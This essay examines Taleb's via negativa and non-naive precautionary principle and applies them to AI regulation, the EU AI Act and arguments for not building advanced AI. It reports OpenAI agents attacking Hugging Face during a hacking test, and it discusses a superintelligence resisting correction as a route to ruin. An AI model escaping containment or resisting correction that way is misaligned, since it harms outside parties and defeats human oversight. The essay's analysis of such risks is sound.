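# Taleb's via negativa in arguments over AI rules and over not building AI

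## What via negativa means, from theology to Taleb's Antifragile

Via negativa, Latin for "the negative way", is the principle of improving a situation by removing or avoiding what harms it rather than by adding something new. The phrase comes from theology, but it is now known mostly through Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk. He used it as the title of the sixth of the seven parts of *Antifragile* (2012), a book about things that gain from disorder. In disputes over artificial intelligence (AI), some people now use this kind of argument to keep the rules for AI few, while others use it to argue that companies should not build certain AI systems at all. Most of them never mention Taleb. Whether the principle helps either side depends on what exactly it is, and Taleb uses the one name for three claims that don't have to be true together.

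### The theological method

Apophatic theology is the tradition of describing God only by saying what God is not. Its proponents argue that every positive word for God comes from human experience of created things and implies limits that cannot apply to God. For example, people who call God "wise" are thinking of human wisdom, which is acquired slowly and can be lost. Around the year 500, an unknown Christian author whom scholars call Pseudo-Dionysius ended a short treatise, *The Mystical Theology*, with a long list of denials: God is not soul or mind, not number or order, not greatness or smallness. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides made the method more systematic in the *Guide of the Perplexed* (about 1190). He argued that calling God powerful should mean only that God does not lack power.

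Maimonides thought that denials add up. Take someone who knows that ships exist but has no idea what a ship is. This person learns that a ship is not a mineral, then that it is not an animal, then that it is not a plant growing in the ground, and comes nearer to the right idea with each exclusion. Pseudo-Dionysius was less hopeful and in the end placed God beyond the denials as well. Taleb's version is closer to the ship. In a passage from the opening of Book VI that Farnam Street's *A Wonderfully Simple Heuristic to Recognize Charlatans* reprints, he describes via negativa as listing what God is not and proceeding by elimination. He adds the old story that Michelangelo made the David by removing everything that was not David. (Pseudo-Dionysius had already used the sculptor as an image.)

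All of this concerns description. It doesn't imply that anyone should remove anything from the world, so Taleb needs further premises to turn it into advice about what to do.

### The three claims

Book VI opens, before chapter 20, with the claim that we know what is wrong more firmly than what is right. Taleb calls this "subtractive epistemology", and the argument for it is the one the philosopher Karl Popper made central to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it. Popper concluded that scientists should try to falsify their theories instead of collecting confirmations. Farnam Street notes that Taleb traces the idea further back, to "skeptical-empirical" schools of medicine in the eastern Mediterranean.

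The logic is sound, but only for statements about all of something. For statements that something exists, the asymmetry is reversed: one black swan proves that black swans exist, and no amount of fruitless searching disproves it. A good demonstration of harm can refute the statement "this drug never does serious harm", but no evidence can finally prove it. This asymmetry between showing harm and showing safety is real, but it does not by itself favour removing over adding, because "taking this away never does serious harm" is just as hard to prove.

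Taleb addresses that gap with a separate claim, that removing a harm has fewer unknown side effects than adding a remedy. In a passage reproduced in Value Investing World's *Nassim Taleb quote* (2013), he limits the claim to subtracting a substance "not seasoned by our evolutionary history". He expects few surprises because removing such a substance returns the body to a state in which people lived for a very long time.

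The remaining claim concerns iatrogenics, which is harm done by an intervention that was meant to help, originally a doctor's treatment. Taleb introduces it in chapter 7 and returns to it in chapter 21. His definition, quoted in Farnam Street's *Iatrogenics*, counts only the damage that exceeds the benefit, and he warns that the damage tends to come late. His example in chapter 7 is a survey of American schoolchildren from the 1930s. Doctors examined 389 children and recommended removing the tonsils of 174. Other doctors then examined the remaining 215 and recommended the operation for 99. A third group recommended it for 52 of the last 116. Each group chose about 45% of the children it saw, which looks more like habit than diagnosis. The benefit of such an operation is visible at once, and the surgeon gets credit for it long before anyone can count the harm.

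Taleb wants to remove interventions, including those that themselves take something away. Tonsillectomy removes tissue, and bloodletting removes blood. Bloodletting was the standard treatment when George Washington lay dying of an infection in 1799, and his doctors drew at least five pints. In both cases, Taleb's via negativa means removing the procedure and going back to the intact body. Anyone who uses the principle therefore has to say what the baseline is and why it deserves trust.

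### Stopping smoking and taking a painkiller

Taleb's favourite medical example, in chapter 22, is smoking. In the passage that Value Investing World reproduces, he suggests that the advice to give up cigarettes helped more than anything else doctors had done in the previous six decades. He quotes the physician Druin Burch, who says that the harm from smoking roughly equals the combined good of every medical intervention since the war, and that getting rid of smoking would do more good than curing every cancer. On deaths alone, the cancer comparison looks too strong for the United States today, where the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes about 480,000 deaths a year to smoking and cancer kills around 600,000 people. Still, the two numbers are of the same order of magnitude, and giving up cigarettes doesn't require a new drug.

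Rofecoxib, a painkiller for sore joints that Merck sold as Vioxx, contrasts with giving up smoking. The blogger jacktlab uses the drug to explain Taleb's reasoning in a post also called *Antifragile*. Decades of studies had established that smoking kills, whereas nobody could have established that a new painkiller was harmless. Giving up smoking brings withdrawal and often some weight gain, both familiar, and leaves the body as it was before tobacco. Rofecoxib could at most relieve a patient's joint pain, but the harm it might do to the rest of the body had no such limit. Harm from a new drug can also take years to emerge. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, five years after launch, when a placebo-controlled trial found more heart attacks and strokes among the people taking it.

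The rofecoxib case fits all three claims, with one correction. It took a large trial to expose the drug's harm because heart attacks are common anyway, and one patient's heart attack doesn't refute the claim that a drug is safe. The black swan is therefore a poor model for how doctors usually learn that a treatment does harm. jacktlab writes that a few cases are enough to show an unacceptable side effect, which is true of rare and unmistakable injuries but not of heart attacks.

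Smoking is also an easy example, because it is among the most harmful habits people have and epidemiologists had measured the harm. "Stop smoking" is good advice because the effect is large and well established. "Take insulin" is good advice for someone with type 1 diabetes for the same reason. Whether the advice removes or adds something matters much less.

### Do people overlook removal?

Taleb complains that people glorify acts of commission and hardly count an omission as an act. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports experimental evidence for something close to this. When an incoming university president asked for ideas for improvement, coders could class 651 of the replies as adding or removing something, and 70 of those (11%) proposed removing something. In another task, people made a coloured grid symmetrical by either filling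 or clearing squares, which took equal effort. Of the 91 who favoured one method, 18 cleared squares.

People might think of removal and reject it, or they might never think of it. To find out which, the researchers offered 197 passers-by on a campus a dollar each to make a Lego structure hold a masonry brick above a figurine. A single block at one corner propped up the roof. Each added block cost ten cents, while removing the corner block was free and let the roof settle flat on the layer below. Of the 98 people whose instructions mentioned only the cost of adding, 40 removed the block, compared with 60 of the 99 who were also told that removing pieces was free.

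A reminder also led more people to suggest removing something when they listed ideas for improving a miniature golf hole. The share who offered at least one removal rose from 28% to 43%, with no detectable change in the share who offered an addition. Among people asked to make the hole worse, the share who offered a removal rose from 28% to 50%, so the habit cannot be only a belief that more is better. In further grid puzzles, people found the subtractive answer more often after practice and less often when a second task distracted them.

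The experiments show that people neglect subtraction. They could not have shown that subtraction is usually better, because the researchers designed the tasks so that removing something was a good answer. Otherwise, a failure to remove would not have suggested that the person hadn't thought of it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that looking for additions first may often serve people well. Someone has to build a thing before anyone can trim it, and designers have usually removed the obviously bad parts already.

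Later studies mostly support the finding. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to replicate *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, by Fillon and colleagues in 2022, and records it as successful. Participants produced 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) had more mixed results. Adults showed no preference for adding on neutral grids, and Swedes removed more than Americans did, but with 55 adults on each of the repeated tasks, the study is too small to cast much doubt on the finding. The largest of the recent studies, *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction on additive and subtractive solution strategies* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), found the bias in more than 1,300 people and a stronger one in the output of two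 older OpenAI language models. The people added less when removing took fewer steps.

Removal is rare partly because people overlook it, but also because leaders have incentives to add. The decision researcher Hal Arkes, in Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense*, pointed out that leaders who add staff and money make friends and no enemies, while subtraction "has serious downsides". All this is a good reason to consider removal every time, and then to judge it on its merits.

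### Where adding is right, and where Taleb intervenes

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. Vaccination ended it, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Vaccination clearly adds something, since it puts a foreign substance into healthy people. If it counted as subtraction because it removed a virus, every successful remedy would count too, as insulin does by removing excess sugar, and the principle would no longer rule anything out. Taleb does not need to redescribe vaccination this way, because Chapter 1 of *Antifragile* treats it as a small dose of harm that makes the body more robust.

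Fire exits pose a different problem for via negativa. A second staircase is wasted floor space except in an emergency, so someone looking for things to remove would consider it early. Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed 72 people in 2017, had only one staircase. The fire spread through combustible cladding added in a recent refurbishment. The case supports both removing a recent addition, the cladding, and adding another staircase.

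jacktlab turns this worry into a general objection: how does anyone know that the part they take away is not a spare on which the whole system will one day depend? The best reply he finds in Taleb is the Lindy effect, the rule of thumb that the longer a technology or practice has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. Remove what is new, then, and be slow to touch what has survived. That seems a better principle than plain removal, but it is a different one, and it gives little guidance when everything under discussion is new.

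A reviewer of *Antifragile* in Times Higher Education complained that Taleb does not show where his propositions work and where they fail. This is fair for much of the book but less so for medicine, where chapter 21 offers a rule. A drug's hidden risks are much the same for everyone who takes it, while its benefit grows with the severity of the illness. A nearly healthy patient therefore has little to gain and much to lose, and a dying patient the reverse. Taleb concludes, in a passage quoted on The Health Care Blog, that "we should not take risks with near-healthy people" and should take many more with people in danger. The blog's objection is that patients should decide this for themselves, since relief that looks trivial to an outsider may change a sufferer's life. Read literally, the rule would also count against vaccinating healthy children, unless it is added that a healthy child in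 the path of an epidemic is already in danger.

Outside medicine, Taleb is more of an interventionist than his reputation suggests. Blackman (2013), in *Taleb on Burkeanism and Non Naive Interventionism*, reprints a passage from chapter 7 in which Taleb denies that he opposes intervention and says he worries equally about doing too little when action is necessary. He supports "staunch intervention" to protect the environment and to limit the damage that large corporations do to the economy. He generally favours limits on size, concentration and speed, and accepts, for instance, that enforced speed limits on highways save lives. He also admires Drachten, a Dutch town that took down its street signs and, by his account, became safer because drivers paid more attention, but he warns against generalising from Drachten to the removal of all rules.

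A speed limit adds a law and police to enforce it, but it also takes away speed, so whether it is an addition or a subtraction depends on what one counts. Taleb counts the speed on the highway, because he thinks crash risk grows disproportionately with speed, and the signs in Drachten, because he thinks signs make drivers placid. His view of where the harm comes from decides each case, and the word "remove" does not settle either. He says he is really after a "systematic protocol" for deciding when to intervene and when to leave a system alone. *Antifragile* does not contain a complete one, but *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which Taleb co-wrote, works out part of it for actions that might do severe harm to the public at large.

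## When Taleb's test calls for refusing a technology, and whether AI meets it

Evidence about a new technology is nearly always incomplete, so a rule that demanded caution whenever evidence was incomplete would stop nearly everything. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) wanted a rule that seldom applies but allows no compromise when it does. Their non-naive precautionary principle applies only where systemic ruin is possible. In those cases, whoever proposes an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. In all other cases, people should weigh costs and benefits as usual. Deciding whether the principle applies requires asking whether the harm could amount to ruin, whether it spreads, and whether its tails are fat.

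### Ruin, spread and fat tails

Ruin is a loss from which the person or system cannot recover. Gamblers who have lost everything cannot win it back, because they have nothing left to bet. Taleb and colleagues mostly have in mind the extinction of humanity or of all life, but their wording is inconsistent, and in the abstract they write of "severe harm to the public domain". A wave of cyberattacks could cause severe harm without causing ruin. Anyone who applies the rule to AI has to say which they mean, and the case for refusing to bargain is much stronger for ruin.

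Systemic harm spreads through a system, whereas local harm stays where it began. A pedestrian who crosses the road at the wrong moment may die, but the mistake doesn't make other pedestrians step out. The authors argue that by studying how the parts of a system connect, analysts can establish that harm would spread without knowing what the harm will be.

A quantity has fat tails when a single extreme case can outweigh all the others combined. Wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion, while body weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Thin tails are typical where many small, independent events add up. When events trigger one another, one cascade can dominate the record, as in the financial crisis of 2008, which followed a long stretch of calm data.

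In Joseph Walker's interview *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan* (2024), Taleb argues for presuming that tails are fat even before an extreme case arrives. One enormous deviation refutes the assumption of thin tails, but a quiet period doesn't refute fat tails, because fat-tailed processes are quiet most of the time. Only knowledge of the mechanism can overturn the presumption. It does so for height, because biology guarantees that nobody will be five kilometres tall, but not for prices, which have no comparable limit.

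Taleb and colleagues combine spread and tails in four quadrants:

| | Harm stays local | Harm spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

The rule applies only where there is a risk of ruin, a condition the table leaves out. The 2008 financial crisis spread around the world and had fat tails, which puts it in the table's bottom right-hand corner, but the world economy recovered. Without the ruin condition, the rule would forbid much of modern banking.

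### Reactors and modified crops

Taleb and colleagues allow nuclear reactors and refuse genetically modified maize. Scientists have studied radiation, meltdowns and waste at length, and an accident at one plant does not set off accidents at others. As Taleb tells Walker, a small reactor that explodes in California does not affect Bogotá. Governments can therefore weigh a reactor's costs and benefits, but should do so with great care because local harm can still be very large. Taleb and colleagues allow nuclear power only in small quantities. They would invoke the precautionary principle against large-scale use, in case it carries a danger that nobody has seen yet, and they leave the threshold between small and large to "direct analysis".

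Taleb and his co-authors argue that genetically modified crops fail the test in any quantity. The crops cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the two. The food also reaches nearly everyone. By 2014 almost 90% of American corn was modified, and corn syrup, oil and starch go into much processed food. Traditional breeders also change genes, but slowly and in one place, so a bad variety tends to die out before it can spread. Engineers can move a gene from a fish to a tomato, and growers can then plant the result over huge areas without first testing it locally for generations. Taleb and his co-authors exempt vaccines because they see no systemic risk in them.

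The main objection to the crop argument is that it assumes, without showing, that modified crops could cause ruin. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (The NESS, 2014), accepts near-zero tolerance for anything that could destroy civilisation but denies that crops could. He argues that invasive species are far riskier than modified plants, and that even after they devastate ecosystems, a new balance evolves. He also complains that the argument leaves out the risks of the alternatives, since without modified crops farmers may need more land and pesticide to grow the same food.

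The philosopher Giovanni Tagliabue, in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category*, doubts that GMOs form a single category that could be feared as a whole. Breeders have produced one herbicide-tolerant maize by inserting a gene and another by using mutagens to alter the plant's own DNA. He asks why only the first should threaten the planet. Tagliabue wants regulators to judge each new variety by its traits, regardless of how it was made.

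In an undated reply to critics, *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*, Taleb accepts only one kind of rebuttal, which is to show that the domain at issue has thin tails or that the effects do not spread through the system. He dismisses the argument that progress requires risk. He also dismisses appeals to scientific consensus, on the grounds that scientists once agreed that trans fats were fine. He is not persuaded by biologists' expertise either, and says that nobody asks a carpenter about the odds at roulette, although carpenters know about wooden wheels. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who is broadly sympathetic to Taleb, praised that line in a 2015 blog post.

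It is a good line, but it also counts against Taleb. A probabilist can work out how long a gambler will last on a given wheel, but cannot tell without examining the wheel whether it has a slot marked "ruin". For crops, a biologist has to do that examination. Novella also argues that the harm would stay local and finite, which is the kind of objection Taleb says he would accept. Taleb and his co-authors show that a modified gene can spread and is hard to recall, but not how its spread would end agriculture or human life. They also cannot rely on the burden of proof, because it shifts to the proposer only once ruin is a real possibility.

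### Taleb's answer on AI

In the interview he published on 20 September 2024, Walker suggested that AI as it then stood did not call for the principle, and asked about systems that could improve themselves. Taleb said he did not see "why we should stop AI". He took the worry to be that a robot colony would take over the world, and objected that a robot cannot climb stairs and that "you can shut down your computer".

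Taleb was wrong about the stairs, since Boston Dynamics had been selling a four-legged robot that climbs them since 2020. Walker pointed out that most people who worry about AI do not think robotics is the obstacle. If AI could automate AI research, he said, it could make itself smarter and then solve robotics. Taleb answered, "let's see if it can do that". If it could, "then you put constraints", but he said nobody should constrain research ahead of time.

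This is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, in which Taleb and colleagues reject waiting for evidence because evidence of ruin comes too late. On a more charitable reading, Taleb is waiting only for a capability that would come before the catastrophe, not for the catastrophe itself. That is a sensible policy if enough time passes between the capability and the harm. But the worry about self-improvement is that this interval could be short, and a government that starts designing constraints only when the capability appears may not finish them in time.

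Taleb also relies on a distinction between research and deployment. He tells Walker that he and his co-authors oppose putting modified organisms into nature but have nothing against research into how to modify them. This makes sense for plants, because a greenhouse can contain them, but AI laboratories have had more trouble containing their systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running them on a hacking test at the time, according to the computer scientist Cal Newport in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), so the harm came from an experiment, before anyone had released a product. Automated AI research would also begin inside the laboratory, on the side of the line that Taleb wants to leave alone. Unlike Taleb, the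 British peer Lord Hunt wants a pause on the research itself, which he argues for in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026).

Taleb has said a good deal about AI since then, but to investors. In January 2025 he complained that people were bidding up AI shares without understanding the technology, as Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 he told Bloomberg that the AI rally was fragile and that some software companies would probably go bankrupt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. The OECD's AI incident monitor listed that warning as an "AI hazard" in *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies Due to AI* (2026), but classed the harm as economic. InternetUA's Ukrainian report of an October 2026 interview (*Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ*) includes the idea that a technology becomes dangerous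 to its own creators, but the example is Apple's near-bankruptcy. None of these remarks is about extinction. Bankruptcy ruins a software company, but in the 2014 paper's terms that is local harm, and the shareholders could have hedged.

### Putting AI through the questions

Tagliabue's complaint about modified crops applies to AI too. Newport notes that the programs that beat people at games, predict the shapes of proteins and steer cars have little to do with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most agents. A chess program raises none of the paper's questions, but they are worth asking about widely used language models and the more capable systems that laboratories hope to build from them.

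A failure in these models could spread widely. A reactor explosion in California would not harm Bogotá, but a bank in Bogotá may run the same language model as a hospital in California, and a trick that gets round its safeguards in one place will probably work in the other. Taleb and colleagues describe the same weakness in the Irish potato crop of the 1840s, where a single blight could destroy nearly identical plants everywhere. Ordinary software has this weakness too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours. Most were working again within days, so this shared failure, though very large, was nowhere near ruin.

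It is harder to judge whether AI's harms have fat tails. Copying an AI system multiplies any fault in it, and Taleb associates multiplication with fat tails. The supply of chips and electricity limits how many copies can run at once, but much more loosely than biology limits human height. Taleb presumes that tails are fat until someone can show otherwise, so by his standard AI's tails count as fat.

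Whether anyone can undo the harm depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot get the copies back, much as nobody can get a gene back out of a wild plant. Taleb's remark about shutting down the computer fits a chatbot running on a desktop computer whose owner has noticed a problem. It fits less well when the model runs in dozens of data centres and hospitals depend on it, or when an agent is attacking another company's machines and its operator hasn't noticed.

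The remaining question is whether AI could cause ruin. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in New Delhi in February 2026 that companies are racing to build systems that could overpower their makers, with civilisation as "collateral damage", Fortune (2026) reported. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) explains in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that such a warning deserves attention even from people who find it far-fetched, because the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. But Price's rule doesn't show how the disaster would happen, and the lack of such a pathway was the problem with the argument against the crops.

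For superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, there is at least a possible path to ruin. A system with its own aims, and more capable than the people trying to stop it, could prevent them from correcting the mistake of building it. A stray gene does not resist removal, so this argument for ruin is better than the one Taleb and his co-authors gave for genetically modified crops. But it holds only if someone can build such a system, and the quickest route anyone has proposed is the one Walker raised, AI that does AI research.

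### Is AI automating AI research?

AI meets Taleb's test to a considerable extent. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. People still do part of the work, so the closed loop that Walker described, in which a system makes itself smarter without them, has not arrived, though it is no longer idle speculation. Taleb never said how much automation would count. The time for constraints has come if he meant AI doing substantial AI research, but not if he meant the closed loop.

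Newport would disagree. In September 2026, employees of the AI company Anthropic said publicly that the kind of system they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, 2026) described a surge of public fear. Newport answered that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. He regards self-improvement as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s to skip the technical details. He also blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI, which he says removed restrictions and contained the test poorly. Millions of programmers, he says, use similar agents with few problems. He expects more "cyber mayhem" of this sort, but not extinction.

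He is right about the evidence so far. The attack shows that agents can do damage outside an experiment, but not that they could escape human control for good. In the terms of the 2014 paper, it is evidence of spread but not of ruin. He has less support for his confidence about the future. One reader pointed out under his post that the leading models scored no better than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. Progress that fast makes it hard to be sure that the remaining steps to superintelligence are many or slow, even though solving a benchmark does not amount to superintelligence.

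The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a more principled objection, quoted in the mathematician Olle Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026). She argues that nobody can say what operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than people, because people don't know how to do it either. Häggström thinks this reasoning would also rule out technologies that people later invented. He cites a passage in *The Black Swan* where Taleb points out that anyone in the Stone Age who could describe the wheel in advance would already know how to make one. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, a Stone Age planner should have dismissed the wheel as baseless speculation, yet people went on to invent it. Häggström's reply shows that the lack of a blueprint is poor evidence against self-improvement, though not that self-improvement will work.

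Taleb and colleagues argue that anyone who distrusts climate models should want more caution, because greater uncertainty widens the range of outcomes and makes terrible ones more likely. By the same logic, Newport's admission that nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible is a reason for care. But the argument needs a credible threat, or it would justify precautions against anything people can imagine. Automated AI research makes the threat from superintelligence credible, which is why Taleb's 2024 answer now looks too relaxed by the standards of his own paper.

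### Rupert Read and "Stupid AI"

The philosopher Rupert Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, reached a different verdict within days of the interview. He spoke at the University of Vienna's conference *AI and the Planet in Crisis* (23 and 24 September 2024). In the abstract of his talk, *What is to be done?*, Read, like Newport, doubts that anyone will build a true superintelligence. He is still alarmed, because he thinks "Stupid AI" could destroy or greatly diminish humanity by making other dangers worse, including accidental nuclear war, dangerous synthetic biology, financial collapse and disinformation. He calls it insanity to leave AI largely unregulated.

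Read's account of how AI could lead to ruin does not depend on robots or runaway self-improvement, so Taleb's objections to Walker do not apply to it. Its weakness is that it lists dangers of very different severity. An engineered pandemic might conceivably end humanity, but a financial collapse, judging by 2008, would not. Read also gives no estimate of how much AI adds to dangers that exist without it. Still, Taleb and Read, who both helped write the test, disagree about AI even though both doubt the robot takeover, which suggests that the test's result depends heavily on the judgement of the person applying it.

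### What to do when a technology fails

In section XI of the paper, Taleb and colleagues write that prevention should be limited to removing threats "via negativa", because a new measure against a danger can create dangers of its own. They compare overreacting to local harm with performing risky surgery on a benign growth. Where ruin is possible, they approve of obstruction and inaction as ways to slow down people with short-term interests.

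Removing something can also do harm. Taleb tells Walker that Mao's campaign to kill China's sparrows let insects multiply and caused the Great Famine, though historians put more of the blame on collectivised farming and grain seizures. The campaign, like bloodletting, was itself an intervention, so applying via negativa would have meant stopping it.

Taleb and his co-authors also recommend adding safeguards, in the form of "boundaries, barriers and separations" that stop a shock from spreading. For AI, that could mean keeping experimental agents off the open internet, or having banks and hospitals avoid relying on the same model. The same advice would count against building one powerful AI to protect people from the others, since that adds a new system with unknown effects. Where no barrier is possible, they ask for rigorous scientific analysis of the global harm before anyone acts. In practice,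 this would require someone to test the systems and someone with the authority to refuse them.

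## Keeping AI rules few by removing and forbidding

Some people who want "minimalist" AI law want fewer rules of any kind and would leave existing law to deal with harm. Others accept new rules but want short prohibitions in place of procedural duties such as filings, audits and risk assessments. These aims can conflict, because each new prohibition adds a rule, and repealing all AI rules would remove the prohibitions too.

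### Fewer rules or shorter ones

The economist John Cochrane wants governments to wait until experience has shown what AI does and what its downsides are, according to the blog post *Cochrane's Law*. The journalist Timothy Lee has asked whether the best AI policy might be no AI policy, since rules slow a technology down and nobody yet knows what they would be regulating. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng has a narrower proposal, according to *How should AI be regulated?*, a post that takes up Lee's question. He wants governments to regulate applications but not the underlying models, much as they regulate guided bombs but not the electric motors inside them. The comparison is weaker for a model that can carry out a cyberattack on request, because that model is both the component and the weapon.

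James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is more moderate. In *Rules for Robots*, he criticises proposals for a federal AI agency and for licences for advanced systems as "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, in which officials adopt a solution before they understand the problem. But he accepts that regulation will be necessary where current law is inadequate and markets fail badly.

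In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica (2026) argues that regulation should prohibit AI from doing whatever is illegal for a person, and go no further. He writes that everyone is capable of crime, yet governments punish the act instead of locking everyone up in advance. He thinks certifying a general-purpose system before release cannot be enough, because nobody can list every task, tool and setting beforehand.

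This is a reasonable point about certification, but governments do restrict explosives before anyone gets hurt, because punishment afterwards comes too late. Stoica also wants continuous, independent assessment of AI systems in use, which is a good deal of procedure. (He co-founded Arena, a company that ranks AI models, so he has a stake in who does the assessing.)

None of these arguments depends on Taleb. Neither Stoica nor the post about Lee and Ng mentions him, and Broughel appeals to half a century of regulatory practice. Anyone who calls these positions via negativa is adding the label themselves.

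### Which one is the intervention?

Suppose a company wants to screen job applicants with an AI system, and the government requires it to test the system for bias first. Via negativa seems to favour repealing the requirement, which would remove a rule, as much as withholding the system, which would remove a technology. The warning about iatrogenics, or harm caused by an intervention, doesn't help until someone decides whether the intervention is the government's requirement or the company's system.

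Adam Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) treats this baseline problem as a choice between letting developers go ahead until someone shows harm and making them wait until they have shown safety. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser deny that doing nothing is neutral, and compare waiting for clarity to letting pollution run its course before cleaning up. They also ask what people are comparing AI with when they complain of its bias and errors, since human advisers have these faults too. They would legislate now and revise later, though they admit that rules tend to outlast the evidence for them.

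Taleb offers two ways to choose a baseline, and neither gives much support to repeal. The first is his preference for what has lasted. AI screening and statutes about AI are both new, while the law against discrimination is much older, so on this view people should keep the old law and be suspicious of both the screening and the statutes. The second is the 2014 precautionary principle, which treats the technology as the intervention, but only where systemic ruin is possible. Unfair hiring is bad but falls short of systemic ruin. So for most of the harms that AI laws address, Taleb's rule creates no presumption for or against regulating, and someone has to weigh the benefits and drawbacks.

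### The EU AI Act after its simplification

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains both prohibitions and requirements. Article 5 bans practices including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, are legal, but their makers must manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation and assess whether the systems comply with the Act.

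The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on 27 July 2026. Its main changes were these:

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | From August 2026 | From December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From August 2027 | From August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Firms must ensure it | Firms must support it, with no guaranteed level |
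| Simplified quality management | Only the smallest firms | All small and medium-sized firms |
| AI in machinery | AI Act duties apply directly | Machinery law will carry equivalent duties |
| Banned practices | Eight | Ten |

These changes remove very little. The EU postponed the high-risk duties but left most of them intact, which disappoints the lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels only gained time. Her criticism is fair about the high-risk duties but leaves out what the EU added. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns that firms that hear only about the delay may miss two new bans.

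The best evidence for short lists is the reason the high-risk duties were delayed. Those duties depend on technical standards, and a firm that follows the official ones is presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated. The bans needed no such standards and applied from February 2025, six months after the Act took effect. But the rules for enforcing them did not apply until August 2026.

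The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. They began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). An app built to undress people in photographs is an easy case, but a general image generator is harder because someone can misuse it for the same purpose. Selling such a generator is illegal only if this output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. To comply, a company may therefore have to clean its training data, filter outputs and correct reported misuse, so for general-purpose systems the prohibition works much like a procedural duty. Legislators used more than 800 words of one recital to explain the scope, with exceptions for cartoons and mammograms.

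### Training a model by punishing mistakes

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a paper on training language models to behave well, Quan Cheng (2026) of Tsinghua University cites Taleb and claims that prohibitions are structurally better. Cheng argues that people's preferences depend on context and can't be fully written down, whereas errors, such as false statements, contradictions and instructions for malware, form a finite list that anyone can check. Each prohibition rules out some responses and never lets any back in. Cheng concludes that after enough prohibitions, nearly any remaining response will be acceptable.

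The last step does not follow. Someone can strike out bad responses forever and still have bad ones left, just as striking out even numbers one by one never removes an odd number. A model that refuses every request also breaks none of the prohibitions. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training. But some of the listed prohibitions also depend on context. For example, whether a response reveals private information depends on whose information it is and who is asking.

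Cheng's is a position paper without new experiments. One of its main supports is a study by Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Cheng's reference list credits it to the wrong authors). They trained two small models from the Qwen family on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program marked every answer right or wrong. In one version the training only made right answers more likely, and in another it only made wrong answers less likely. Two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, did both. One of the two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored as follows on test problems from the same collection:

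| Training | Solved on one try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewarding right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Punishing wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

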